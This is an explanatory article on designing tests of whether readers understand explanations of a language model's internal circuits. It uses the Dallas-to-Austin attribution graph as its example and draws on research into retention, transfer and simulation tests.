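# Measuring whether readers understand an explanation of a model's internal mechanism

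## Circuit explanations and what it means to understand one

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by finding what its internal parts do and how they affect one another. Researchers usually present their findings as a diagram, a few paragraphs of prose, or both. They hope that other people will use these explanations to predict what a model will do or to check it for hidden problems, which only works if readers understand them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who present a system for describing circuits automatically in *ADAG*, point out that after researchers have found and verified a circuit, "much work remains" before a human can read it. Researchers then need separate tests to find out whether the human has understood it.

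### The Dallas circuit

The field's standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025. The paper is a set of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and it continued with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a near-identical sentence in its training data. Either way the output would be "Austin", so the researchers had to examine the model's internal computation to find out how it reached the answer.

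The researchers looked for features, which are directions or units inside a network that respond to a recognisable concept. Single neurons are usually thought to respond to several unrelated things at once, so Anthropic trained a second network to re-express the model's activity as features that are easier to read. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In Haiku they found features for the idea of a capital city, some of which respond in several languages, and features for various Texas-related contexts. They then grouped features that play the same part on this prompt into "supernodes". For example, a handful of Texas features became a single box marked "Texas".

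An attribution graph is a diagram whose nodes are features and whose arrows show how much each feature contributed to others and to the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, defines the weight of an arrow as the activity of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. The weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. In a made-up example, "Dallas" sends 6 to "Texas" and "state" sends 2, so "Texas" receives 8, three quarters of it from "Dallas". The graph depicts a circuit, which is a set of internal parts, with the causal links between them, that produces a given behaviour.

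The graph describes the more readable substitute network and only indirectly the model itself. Anthropic's researchers therefore treat it as a hypothesis and test it with interventions, in which they suppress, amplify or replace an internal part of the real model and watch what changes. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features that push the model to name a capital changed little, and the model named other states' capitals. When they replaced "Texas" with "California", the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing it with "Georgia" produced "Atlanta", and replacing it with "Byzantine Empire" produced "Constantinople". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, takes the California result as a sign that the model uses the intermediate step to reach its answer.

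Memorisation still plays a part, because the graph also contains what *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* calls a "shortcut", an arrow that runs from "Dallas" towards "Austin" without passing through "Texas". During the California swap, the answer changed even though the "Dallas" features stayed on. This suggests that the shortcut is the weaker route, but it isn't a clean measurement because the injected "California" features were pushing strongly towards a different answer.

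Other researchers have found much the same circuit in other models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced it in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using raw neurons instead of learned features, and found six groups of neurons that match Anthropic's groups.

### One circuit, three formats

As a graph, the Dallas circuit needs seven boxes. "Dallas", "state" and "capital" sit in the bottom row, above the words of the prompt that activate them. "Texas" and "say a capital" sit in the middle, "say Austin" sits above those, and the output word "Austin" is at the top. The arrows run as follows:

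- "Dallas" → "Texas", and a smaller arrow "state" → "Texas"
- "capital" → "say a capital"
- "Texas" → "say Austin", and "say a capital" → "say Austin"
- "say Austin" → the output, with further arrows straight to the output from "Texas" and from "say a capital"
- "Dallas" → "say Austin", drawn thin: the shortcut

As a narrative, the same circuit comes out like this:

> The word "Dallas" and, to a lesser extent, the word "state" activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital city. Together, these two groups of features raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and by activating other features that promote that word. "Dallas" also promotes "Austin" through a weaker link that bypasses the Texas features.

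The combined format prints the narrative beside the graph and links them, for example by numbering the arrows and repeating those numbers in the sentences. All three versions make the same claims about the model. If the narrative mentioned the shortcut and the graph left it out, a comparison between their readers would measure the effect of content as well as format.

All three also leave out nearly everything. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports a graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 1,182 features even after a cut-off had removed the less influential ones. The human-made version on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting models, keeps 21 features in five groups, and only about 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through them. Software such as the library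 described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose how much influence the graph should retain. People still do most of the grouping and labelling, which takes one to two researcher-hours for a full graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Dallas is also a favourable case, since Anthropic's team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

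### Faithful, liked, understood

People may mean any of three things by a "good" explanation, and an explanation that is good in one sense may not be good in the others.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, whether or not anyone understands it. Researchers can measure it without a single reader. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues keep the circuit running, hold every unit outside it at its average value, and see how much of the model's behaviour survives:

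faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) ÷ (whole model − everything averaged)

Each term is a score for how strongly the model prefers the right word to a wrong one. If the whole model scores 5, the circuit alone 4, and the model with everything averaged 1, faithfulness is (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.75. Ameisen and colleagues use a more demanding notion, mechanistic faithfulness, which requires interventions to have the effects that the graph predicts. They compared the influence that their graphs assign between pairs of features with the effect of removing the upstream feature, and got a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement). They rightly list interpretability as a separate question.

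Understanding is a fact about the reader, so a high comprehension score is no evidence that an explanation is true, nor does a high faithfulness score show that anyone understands it. Anyone can grasp the explanation "the model has memorised this sentence" in seconds and pass any quiz on it, but it is mostly wrong as an account of the Dallas circuit. The graph with 1,182 features describes the computation far more fully, but hardly anyone could understand it.

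Liking an explanation is different from understanding it, and user studies generally have to ask about it separately. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), a study of a tool that explains model internals, 18 computer science undergraduates rated each page for visual clarity, ease of use and plausibility, then answered three multiple-choice questions about it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), a study of explanations of machine-learning systems, separates these measures further. Participants answered comprehension questions, gave their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and separately rated their agreement with the statement "the explanation is easy to understand".

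The gap between faithfulness and understanding makes it unclear where a test's answer key should come from. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "state" group in Llama, the model's top answer did not change, although "state" has its own box in the graph. A reader who predicted a change might have understood the graph and still been wrong about the model. A demonstration by Lin (2025) in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, has a milder version of the problem. With the "Texas" step suppressed, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Nothing in the graph points to Albany, but a careful reader can work out that the model will probably still name a capital, and that it will be some other state's. A fair key therefore has to accept that prediction.

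### Asking about the Dallas circuit

Researchers can choose from several measures of understanding. Each appears below with an example question for someone who has read about the Dallas circuit.

| Measure | What the reader does | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Retention test | Recalls or recognises the content of the explanation | Which state do the model's features represent on the way from "Dallas" to "Austin"? |
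| Transfer test | Uses the explanation to solve a problem that it did not answer | The model wrongly answers "Oklahoma City". Which step most likely failed? |
| Forward simulation | Predicts the output for a given input | What will the model output after "the capital of the state containing Oakland is"? |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predicts the effect of editing the input, or chooses an edit | Which one word would you change to make the model answer "Atlanta"? |
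| Intervention prediction | Predicts the effect of changing an internal part | Researchers suppress the "Texas" features and leave the prompt alone. What kind of word will the model output? |
| Self-rated understanding | Judges their own grasp on a scale | From 1 to 7, how well do you understand how the model arrives at "Austin"? |
| Proxy task | Does a simplified task in place of the real work | Here are explanations of ten answers. Which answers did the model produce from memory? |

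That proxy task might stand in for the work of an engineer who has to find out why a model in daily use keeps naming the wrong capitals, and fix the error.

Some of these questions ask about a new city, which assumes that the model handles Oakland the way it handles Dallas. An attribution graph cannot establish this by itself. A 2025 review by researchers from several laboratories, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares such graphs to "execution traces", which record a single run rather than the general procedure. For capitals, the assumption holds up well. Anthropic's graph for Oakland has the same shape as the one for Dallas, with "California" in place of "Texas", and Patel and colleagues recovered a group of features for the intermediate place on 97 of 100 prompts about states and countries. If nobody has checked a behaviour in this way, a test could mark readers down for a sensible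 inference that happens to be wrong about the model.

### What a score has to beat

Suppose a test has twelve questions with four options each. A reader who guesses blindly will get about three right, the chance level of 25%, so a score of three is no evidence of understanding.

Beating chance doesn't show much either, because the Oakland question mostly tests American geography, and a person who has never heard of circuits can answer "Sacramento." The test therefore needs a no-explanation baseline, which is the score of comparable people who take it without seeing the explanation. If they average eight out of twelve and readers of the explanation average ten, the explanation raised the average by two, even though its readers beat chance by seven.

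Patel and colleagues found the same gap in an experiment without human readers. They gave a language model the description of a group of features and asked it which of ten candidates belonged to the group, so chance was 10%. The model scored 66.6% on groups that people had put together and 22.1% on groups put together at random. The random groups are therefore a fairer baseline than chance for measuring how much sensible grouping adds.

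Scores near the maximum are also hard to interpret. If graph readers average 11.8 out of 12 and narrative readers 11.9, the formats may be equally good, or the questions may be too easy to reveal a difference, which is called a ceiling effect. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* reports that participants with intermediate experience answered 98% of the questions correctly and experts answered all of them. It interprets the small gap between experience levels as a sign that the tool lowered the barriers to comprehension. The tool may have done so, but easy questions would have produced the same scores.

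### The rival views

Each measure has a view of understanding behind it:

- **Recall.** Readers who cannot reproduce the main steps of an explanation have not understood it.
- **Use in new problems.** Anyone can repeat a sentence, so understanding shows only when readers solve something that the explanation left open.
- **Prediction of outputs.** To understand a model is to know what it will do with a given input.
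- **Prediction of interventions.** A circuit is a claim about causes, so a reader who has grasped it knows what happens when one of its parts changes.
- **Self-rating.** Readers have the most direct access to whether an explanation made sense to them.
- **Practical success.** Explanations are tools, and people who do the job better with one have understood as much of it as they need.

The views differ on whether a correct "Sacramento" reflects any grasp of the intermediate step or only a knowledge of state capitals. They also differ on how far people can judge their own understanding, and on whether success on a simplified task carries over to the real one. In comparisons between formats, a question built around boxes and arrows may favour people who studied a diagram of that kind. Another question is whether a language model could take the test in place of human participants, who are slow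 and expensive to recruit.

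## Testing recall and the use of knowledge in new problems

For more than thirty years, Richard Mayer of the University of California, Santa Barbara, has given students short lessons on how a bicycle pump, a car's brakes or a lightning storm works, followed by a retention test and a transfer test. These lessons are a reasonable stand-in for circuit explanations because each describes a system in which a change in one part causes a change in another.

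Mayer (1997), in *Multimedia Learning*, describes a student with no background in meteorology who reads about 600 words on how lightning forms, including the full chain of causes. A few minutes later, the student cannot answer a question that requires reasoning about the passage, and does no better than a comparable student who never read it. A retention test alone might not reveal this failure, since the student may remember much of the text.

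### Understanding as a mental model

Mayer argues that readers understand an explanation when they have built a mental model of the system. They can then change one part in their heads and follow the effects through to the others. In a pump, for example, pressing the handle raises the pressure in the cylinder above the pressure outside, which drives air out through the hose. A reader could know that air comes out because somebody pressed the handle, and even that pressing harder pushes out more air, without knowing this mechanism.

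A reader might explain the Dallas circuit with a description ("The model said Austin because the prompt asked for a capital") or a rule ("the model names the capital of whatever state the city is in"). A reader with a mental model can trace the steps from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Readers can answer many questions about the model's output with the rule alone, so a test of understanding needs some questions that require more than the rule.

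Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so Mayer infers it from success on transfer problems. A 1981 experiment he did with Bromage provides some evidence for this inference. Students read a passage about how cameras work and then solved problems. Those who succeeded tended to remember how a change in one part affected another, more than they remembered descriptions or rules. This is only a correlation, and more able students might simply be better at both remembering these effects and solving problems, but the result fits the idea that people solve such problems by running a mental model.

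### How a test session runs

*Cognitive Principles of Multimedia Learning* (Moreno and Mayer, 1999) describes a typical procedure. College students filled in a questionnaire about their knowledge of the weather, then watched a 180-second animation about lightning with spoken or printed words. The retention test had a single instruction, to write down an explanation of how lightning works. The transfer test had four questions, each on a separate sheet. For the matching test, students circled and labeled items such as the updraft and the freezing level on frames from the animation.

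Transfer questions in this tradition ask for different kinds of reasoning:

- **Redesign.** The reader changes the system to serve a purpose, for example to make lightning less intense or a pump more reliable.
- **Troubleshooting.** The reader explains a failure. Why might there be clouds but no lightning? Why does no air come out of a pump when the handle moves normally?
- **Prediction.** The reader works out what a changed condition would do. The lightning test comes closest to this when it asks what air temperature has to do with lightning.
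- **Underlying principle.** The reader explains why the system works at all, such as why air enters a pump.

The lightning test's question about principle is "What causes lightning?", which is hard to tell apart from the retention prompt, and a student could answer it by repeating the lesson. Whether such a question measures transfer depends on which answers the scorers accept. In the pump test, Mayer's scorers accepted "a vacuum" as the reason air enters, although the short narration never mentions a vacuum. They rejected the answer that air leaves because it is pushed out.

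*Aids to computer-based multimedia learning* (Mayer and Moreno, 2002) describes asking students for as many answers as they can think of. Scores on such a question depend partly on the time limit, because someone with five minutes will usually write more than someone with two, so readers of every format need the same limit. It should also be long enough that most people run out of ideas before they run out of time, since a short limit lowers the scores of slow writers.

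### Questions for the Dallas circuit

A retention prompt for the Dallas circuit could follow the lightning one closely: "Please write down an explanation of how the model gets from this prompt to 'Austin'." Transfer questions take more work, because researchers have to decide in advance which answers to accept.

| Kind | Question | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign | What could you change, in the prompt or inside the model, to make "Austin" a less likely answer? | Replace "Dallas" with a city in another state; suppress the "Texas" features | Train the model better |
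| Troubleshooting | The model answers "Houston". What could have gone wrong? | The features that push it to name a capital were too weak | It made a mistake about Texas |
| Prediction | Someone replaces "state" with "region" in the prompt. What happens to the "Texas" features? | They may weaken a little but stay active, because "Dallas" contributes more | They switch off |
| Principle | How could the model name the right capital for a city that never appeared beside that capital in its training data? | It can get from the city to the state, and combine the state with the request for a capital | It has a lot of data about geography |

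The rejected answers fail because a person could give them without having any idea of the mechanism, even though most are true, or at least not false. Mayer's scorers applied the same standard to answers about the pump. They gave a point for "use airtight seals" as a way to make it more reliable but not for "use better materials", and they accepted "a stuck valve" as a diagnosis but not "the pump is broken".

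Some of the accepted answers have the same weakness. Anyone can suggest naming a city in another state without reading about the circuit. This will show up in the no-explanation baseline, and the researchers can then either drop the answer from the key or keep it and subtract the baseline. The question about "region" is much harder to answer without the explanation because it depends on the relative size of two arrows.

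A graph can mislead a careful reader about the model, as with the "state" features in Llama, so researchers should run whatever interventions and edits they can before finalizing the answer key. If a reasonable inference turns out to be false, they can give credit for it or remove the question. Tests of how well readers understand pumps don't have this problem, because everyone agrees about how pumps work.

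### From answers to scores

Researchers commonly score free recall by idea units. They divide the explanation into separate claims and give a point for each one that the reader reproduces in any wording. The narrative version of the Dallas circuit has about seven:

1. "Dallas" activates the "Texas" features.
2. "State" also activates them, but less.
3. "Capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital.
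4. Both groups of features promote "Austin" directly.
5. Both groups also activate other features that promote "Austin".
6. "Dallas" promotes "Austin" by a link that bypasses "Texas".
7. This link is weak.

Suppose a reader writes, "It works out that Dallas is in Texas and that it needs a capital, so it says Austin." This answer contains the first unit and probably the third, although the reader never says which word of the prompt is responsible. Whether it contains the fourth depends on how much the scorer reads into "so". One scorer might give one point and another three. A sensible person might also write this sentence without having seen any explanation, which is a good reason to collect a baseline for recall as well as for transfer.

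Transfer scoring leaves even more to judgement. Mayer counted the solutions that were "both correct and creative" across the questions. If a reader writes both "the capital part didn't kick in" and "the features that push it to name a capital were too weak", the scorer has to decide whether those are one solution or two.

Subjective scoring is a fair objection to these tests, but researchers can measure how bad the problem is. Two people score the same answers separately, without knowing which format each reader saw. Suppose they judge 100 answers, each of them accepts 70, and they agree on 86. Agreement of 86% sounds high, but two scorers who each accepted 70% at random would agree on 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

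kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.67, the scorers apply a similar standard but disagree often enough to make a small difference between formats hard to detect. The usual remedy is to write a more detailed scoring key with examples of borderline answers, and to have the scorers practise on those examples before they start.

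The small number of questions is harder to put right. Mayer and Moreno report transfer tests of four or five problems, so one unlucky question can change a reader's score a lot. Test designers express this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between readers and not from luck. If a four-question test has a reliability of 0.5, a standard formula estimates what happens when researchers make it *k* times as long with similar questions:

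new reliability = (*k* × 0.5) ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.5)

Eight questions would give a reliability of 0.67 and twelve would give 0.75. With enough readers, a test with low reliability can still compare group averages, but it cannot establish whether a particular engineer has understood a circuit. Twelve good transfer questions are also hard to write about a circuit with seven boxes, so a longer test would need several circuits.

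Counting solutions also rewards people who produce a lot of ideas. A careful reader who writes down only the most likely cause of the "Houston" error gets one point, while a less careful reader who lists four possible causes may get four. Capping the credit for each question would reduce this advantage but would also narrow the range of scores.

### What the two scores show together

In *Introduction to Multimedia Learning*, Mayer and Fiorella interpret retention and transfer scores together. Readers who do poorly on both have learned nothing. Good retention with poor transfer indicates rote learning, in which the reader has learned separate facts but cannot use them in a new situation. When both scores are good, they call the result meaningful learning and infer that the reader has connected the facts into a single structure.

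The pump lesson produced each of these patterns. Students who only heard the narration remembered some of it but had trouble with the problems. Students who only watched the animation did badly on both tests, and those who got narration and animation together did well on both. A rote learner studying the Dallas circuit might write down all seven idea units but, when asked about "Houston", answer only that the model got its geography wrong.

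This scheme names three of the four possible combinations of good or poor retention and transfer. In a test of circuit explanations, the fourth, poor retention with good transfer, could mean that readers kept the gist and forgot the details. More worryingly, it could mean that people can answer the transfer questions without the explanation. The baseline separates these cases, because people who never saw the explanation would do well only in the second case.

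What counts as "good" or "poor" also depends on the baseline, so the patterns are more useful for comparing groups than for sorting individual readers into types.

### How much a format can change transfer scores

Mayer's best-known result comes from comparing lessons in words and pictures with lessons in words alone. Mayer (2023), in *Research-Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction*, reports 13 such comparisons on transfer tests. According to Mayer and Fiorella, words and pictures led to higher scores in all 13. The median effect size was *d* = 1.35.

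The statistic *d* expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread of individual scores:

*d* = (average with words and pictures − average with words alone) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from their average. If readers of text average 4.0 acceptable answers, readers of text with pictures average 6.7, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is the difference of 2.7 divided by 2, or 1.35. If scores are bell-shaped and equally spread in both groups, the average reader of text with pictures would score higher than about 91% of those who read only text. Mayer treats any *d* above 0.40 as important for education, and 1.35 is more than three times that threshold.

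There are good reasons not to expect an effect this large from circuit explanations. All 13 comparisons come from Mayer and his colleagues. Many of their lessons were very short. Mayer and Moreno list animations of 30 seconds for the pump, 45 for the brakes, 60 for the lungs and 140 for lightning. Students usually took the tests right after the lesson. Participants were often people for whom pictures help most. In his 1997 review of eight of these experiments, Mayer counted only students with little prior knowledge and high spatial ability wherever he had the data. Selecting students this way can raise *d* both by increasing the difference between the averages and by narrowing the spread that it is divided by.

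In *The Future of Multimedia Learning*, Mayer answers the complaint that his results do not replicate by pointing to more than 200 experimental comparisons by his group, across all of its design principles. He also calls for studies in real classrooms, with more varied learners and with measures beyond retention and transfer tests given at the end. Replication within one laboratory shows that the effect is stable under that laboratory's conditions, but not how large it would be elsewhere.

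Independent evidence suggests a much smaller effect. In *Effects of Adding Illustrations to Texts on Students' Science Achievement*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined 121 effects from 63 studies, published over five decades, with 7,621 students in total. Adding illustrations to science texts raised achievement by *g* = 0.232 (95% confidence interval 0.166 to 0.298), where *g* is *d* with a small correction for sample size. On the same assumptions as before, the average reader of the illustrated text would score higher than about 59% of readers of the text alone.

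The two figures measure slightly different things. Lei and colleagues included many kinds of text, picture and test, and found larger effects for cause-and-effect texts, flow diagrams and tests of understanding and transfer. Mayer's experiments largely fit that description, as would a test of circuit explanations, so 0.232 is probably too low for such a test. But 1.35 is a poor basis for planning a study. About ten readers per format would usually be enough to detect an effect of that size, whereas an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.232 requires nearly 300 per format.

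*A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* covers 591 effects from 92 articles that Mayer wrote or co-wrote between 1990 and 2022. Its overall *g* of 0.37 does not contradict the 1.35, because it averages all his design principles, including some that made little difference. For text with diagrams, it found large, consistent effects on factual questions as well as on inference and transfer. Diagrams may help people remember an explanation as well as use it, so a retention test may also detect differences between formats.

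### Testing diagrams of information systems

Circuit graphs look more like the diagrams that software engineers draw of an organisation's data and processes than like a picture of a pump. Researchers on information systems had many competing styles of diagram and little evidence about which ones people understood. Gemino and Wand, in *Evaluating Modeling Techniques Based on Models of Learning*, used Mayer's tests to compare the styles.

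The influences on a reader's understanding of a diagram can be sorted into three groups: the diagram's content, how it presents that content, and what the reader already knows about the subject and about diagrams of that type. To measure the effect of presentation, researchers have to hold the content and the readers' knowledge constant. A comparison of circuit formats therefore needs equal content, and random assignment or matching so that each format gets readers with similar experience.

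Gemino and Wand recommend having participants study a diagram and then taking it away. Participants then answer comprehension questions about what was in the diagram, followed by problems whose answers were not in it. One of the experiments they describe, by Bodart, Patel, Sim and Weber, used two versions of a diagram of how a bus company organises its tours. A comprehension question asked whether a trip could consist of more than one route segment. A problem asked participants to imagine that every seat on a bus was taken and a passenger was still waiting to board, and to suggest what could have happened.

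The two groups scored equally well on comprehension, but people who had seen the version that theory favoured gave significantly more correct answers to the problems. Gemino and Wand report the same pattern in two further studies of other types of diagram. They conclude that comprehending a diagram's elements is necessary for understanding the system it represents, but does not guarantee it.

This is good evidence that a transfer test can detect differences that a comprehension test misses, but weaker evidence that the two tests measure different things, because harder comprehension questions might also have shown a difference. Guessing alone gets half of yes-or-no questions right, such as the one about route segments, and easy questions produce a ceiling effect.

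Taking the explanation away stops readers from copying answers from it, but it can also make forgetting look like a failure to understand. A reader who followed the circuit perfectly and then forgot the arrow from "state" will fail the question about "region". Researchers who use circuit explanations at work normally have the graph open. A test could let half the readers consult the explanation during the transfer questions and take it away from the rest. If readers who can see the graph still score low, forgetting cannot be the reason.

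### Testing again after a delay

Most of these tests are given minutes after the lesson, and an early advantage may not last. In *Are the Learning Benefits of Causal Diagrams Durable?*, Carbonneau, Marley and colleagues (2019) had 194 teacher-education undergraduates read a text about plate tectonics, with or without a causal diagram. Right after reading, the diagram group scored higher and rated the material as less difficult. When the students repeated the same measures after a randomly assigned delay, the advantage was gone.

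The result shows that an immediate gain may not last, but it leaves the cause open. The diagram group may have forgotten more. The text group may also have caught up by learning from the first test, which everyone took. Education Week (2009) describes an experiment in which Cheryl Johnson and Mayer showed 282 students the lightning animation, then had some watch it again and others write a description of how lightning works. A week later, those who had written the description did better on a retention test than those who had watched twice.

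A cleaner design would test some readers only right after reading and others only after the delay. This needs more participants, since each reader supplies one score instead of two. Sample size also limits the plate tectonics experiment. It divided 194 people by format and again by length of delay, so the groups were fairly small, and a modest advantage could have lasted without being detected.

Whether a circuit test needs a delay after reading depends on how people will use the explanation. Someone debugging a model with the graph at hand can look up whatever they have forgotten. But someone who studies ten circuits to recognise similar faults months later has to remember them, and an immediate test doesn't measure whether they will.

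### What readers already know

Transfer scores depend heavily on knowledge that the lesson did not supply. To suggest that a pump has a hole in its cylinder, a student must know that air escapes through holes, which the lesson never mentions. A student who understands how the valves and piston work might still not think of a hole, while another might earn the point from experience with a punctured tyre.

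Mayer's group screens participants for prior knowledge. Moreno and Mayer gave students a checklist of seven statements, such as "I know what a cold front is", and asked them to rate their knowledge of the weather from 1 to 5. Each student's score was the rating plus the number of statements ticked. In the first experiment, they discarded the data of ten students who scored above 6 and tested ten others instead. A version for circuits might include "I have read an attribution graph before" and "I can name the capitals of most US states".

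Screening out readers with prior knowledge makes the experiment more sensitive but limits the conclusion to beginners. In three experiments that Mayer reviewed, on brakes, pumps and generators, adding illustrations to text raised transfer scores by 87%, 69% and 52% among students with little mechanical knowledge, but by 15%, 8% and 11% among students with more. In a lightning experiment, placing words and pictures together instead of on separate pages raised beginners' scores by 81% but did not raise those of knowledgeable students. Mayer argues that people who know how pistons and valves work can form their own images from the text.

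Readers' prior knowledge matters a lot for circuit explanations, because their main readers are researchers and engineers who already know how neural networks work. A study that recruits members of the public could find a large advantage for the combined format that mostly disappears among researchers and engineers. A better study would recruit both groups, record what each person knows beforehand, and report the formats' scores separately for each group. Each group would also need its own no-explanation baseline, since an expert who has never seen the Dallas graph may still guess that the model passes through "Texas".

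## Testing whether readers can predict the model's outputs

Good transfer questions are slow to write, and people have to grade the answers. Asking readers to predict the model's outputs largely avoids both problems, because researchers can run the model on as many inputs as they like and use the actual outputs as the answer key.

Many researchers also think prediction is the right test in principle, since it is odd to claim to understand a model with no idea what it will do next. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model "simulatable" if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They take this ability as a sign that the person understands why the model behaves as it does. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, make the weaker claim that prediction is one of several abilities that count as evidence of understanding,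 and a minimal requirement for a useful explanation. If an explanation doesn't help people predict a model under controlled conditions, it probably won't help them make decisions in practice.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The usual definitions come from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that the field largely relied on a sense that people would know interpretability when they saw it, and they proposed simple experiments that could replace this intuition. In two of them, a person simulates the model, which means working out its output without running it:

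- **Forward simulation.** The person sees an explanation and an input, and predicts the model's output.
- **Counterfactual simulation.** The person sees an explanation, an input and the model's output for that input, and works out what to change in the input to get a different, specified output.

A reader's prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. If a model gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a reader who predicts "Canberra" gets no credit.

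Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of counterfactual simulation allows variants. In the most common one, the researchers edit the input and the person predicts the new output. Hase and Bansal chose this version because it is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits.

The same reader can score quite differently on the two versions. Suppose researchers change "Dallas" to "Savannah" in the prompt about state capitals and ask what the model will output. Only "Atlanta" is correct. If they instead ask for an edit that produces "Atlanta", any city in Georgia will do, and the reader has to think of only one. Each version also needs its own baseline for guessing, because someone who guesses between two possible outputs will be right half the time, while a random edit will hardly ever produce a particular word.

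In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues reviewed 97 studies in which people used explanations of AI systems. They list 25 as measuring understanding objectively, with forward simulation as one of the main methods. Explanations had mixed effects on these measures.

### Hase and Bansal's protocol

Hase and Bansal used two simple models. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used tabular data, such as a person's age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

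The forward test had four steps:

1. Students studied 16 inputs along with the true answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They returned to the 16 examples from the first step, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

They could not look back at the examples while making predictions.

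The counterfactual test had two rounds. In both, students saw an input, its true answer, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They then predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the model's output for the original input.

In both tests, the score is the change in accuracy:

effect of explanations = accuracy after explanations − accuracy before explanations

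For example, if a student gets 20 of 32 predictions right before seeing explanations (62.5%) and 24 right afterwards (75%), the effect is 12.5 percentage points. Another student who goes from 26 to 27 ends with higher accuracy, but the effect is only about 3 points.

Hase and Bansal were the first to combine four controls, each of which closes off a way to score well without understanding the model:

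- **They kept explained inputs apart from test inputs.** Many explanations give away the output. LIME, for instance, estimates how much each word or value in one input pushed the output up or down, and displays the probability of the predicted class. Anyone who sees this for a test input can read off the answer. Three earlier studies had used the same inputs for explanation and testing. A circuit test could easily repeat the mistake, since the Dallas graph has "Austin" at the top.
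- **They measured an unexplained baseline.** People learn about a model from examples of its outputs alone. Without the first two steps, the researchers would have credited the explanations with this learning.
- **They balanced the inputs by whether the model was correct.** The film-review model was right about 81% of the time. A student who ignored it and simply judged every review correctly would match about 81% of its outputs. When the model is wrong on half of the test inputs, the same strategy scores 50%. In the counterfactual test, the edit changed the output half the time, so always answering "no change" would not help either.
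- **They made students answer every question.** Suppose an explanation gives a reliable rule that applies to only 4 of 32 inputs. A student who could skip the rest would score 100%. A student who has to guess on the other 28 will get about 18 right in total, or 56%, which better reflects how little the rule covers.

Students saw the same examples and test inputs twice, so practice alone might have improved their predictions a little. The study had no control group that went through the same steps without explanations, so the size of this effect is unknown. Practice probably made little difference here, because most of the improvements were close to zero, but a longer test would need a control group.

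### What the explanations added

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They dropped two who failed a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. They then tested ten of the remaining 29 again with a new dataset and a new type of explanation, which gave 39 sets of answers and 2,166 predictions in total.

Besides LIME, the study covered three other methods and a composite of all four. Anchor gives a rule under which the model very probably produces the same output. The prototype method shows the known case the model treats as most similar to the input. The decision-boundary method lists a series of edits that would flip the output.

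The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The first two columns of numbers combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data, so every prediction counts twice.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | 11.25 ± 8.83 | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
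| Anchor | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | 9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two of the gains are statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 points, and prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.53. Even these are somewhat uncertain, because the table contains 20 comparisons and about one in 20 would look significant if none of the explanations had an effect.

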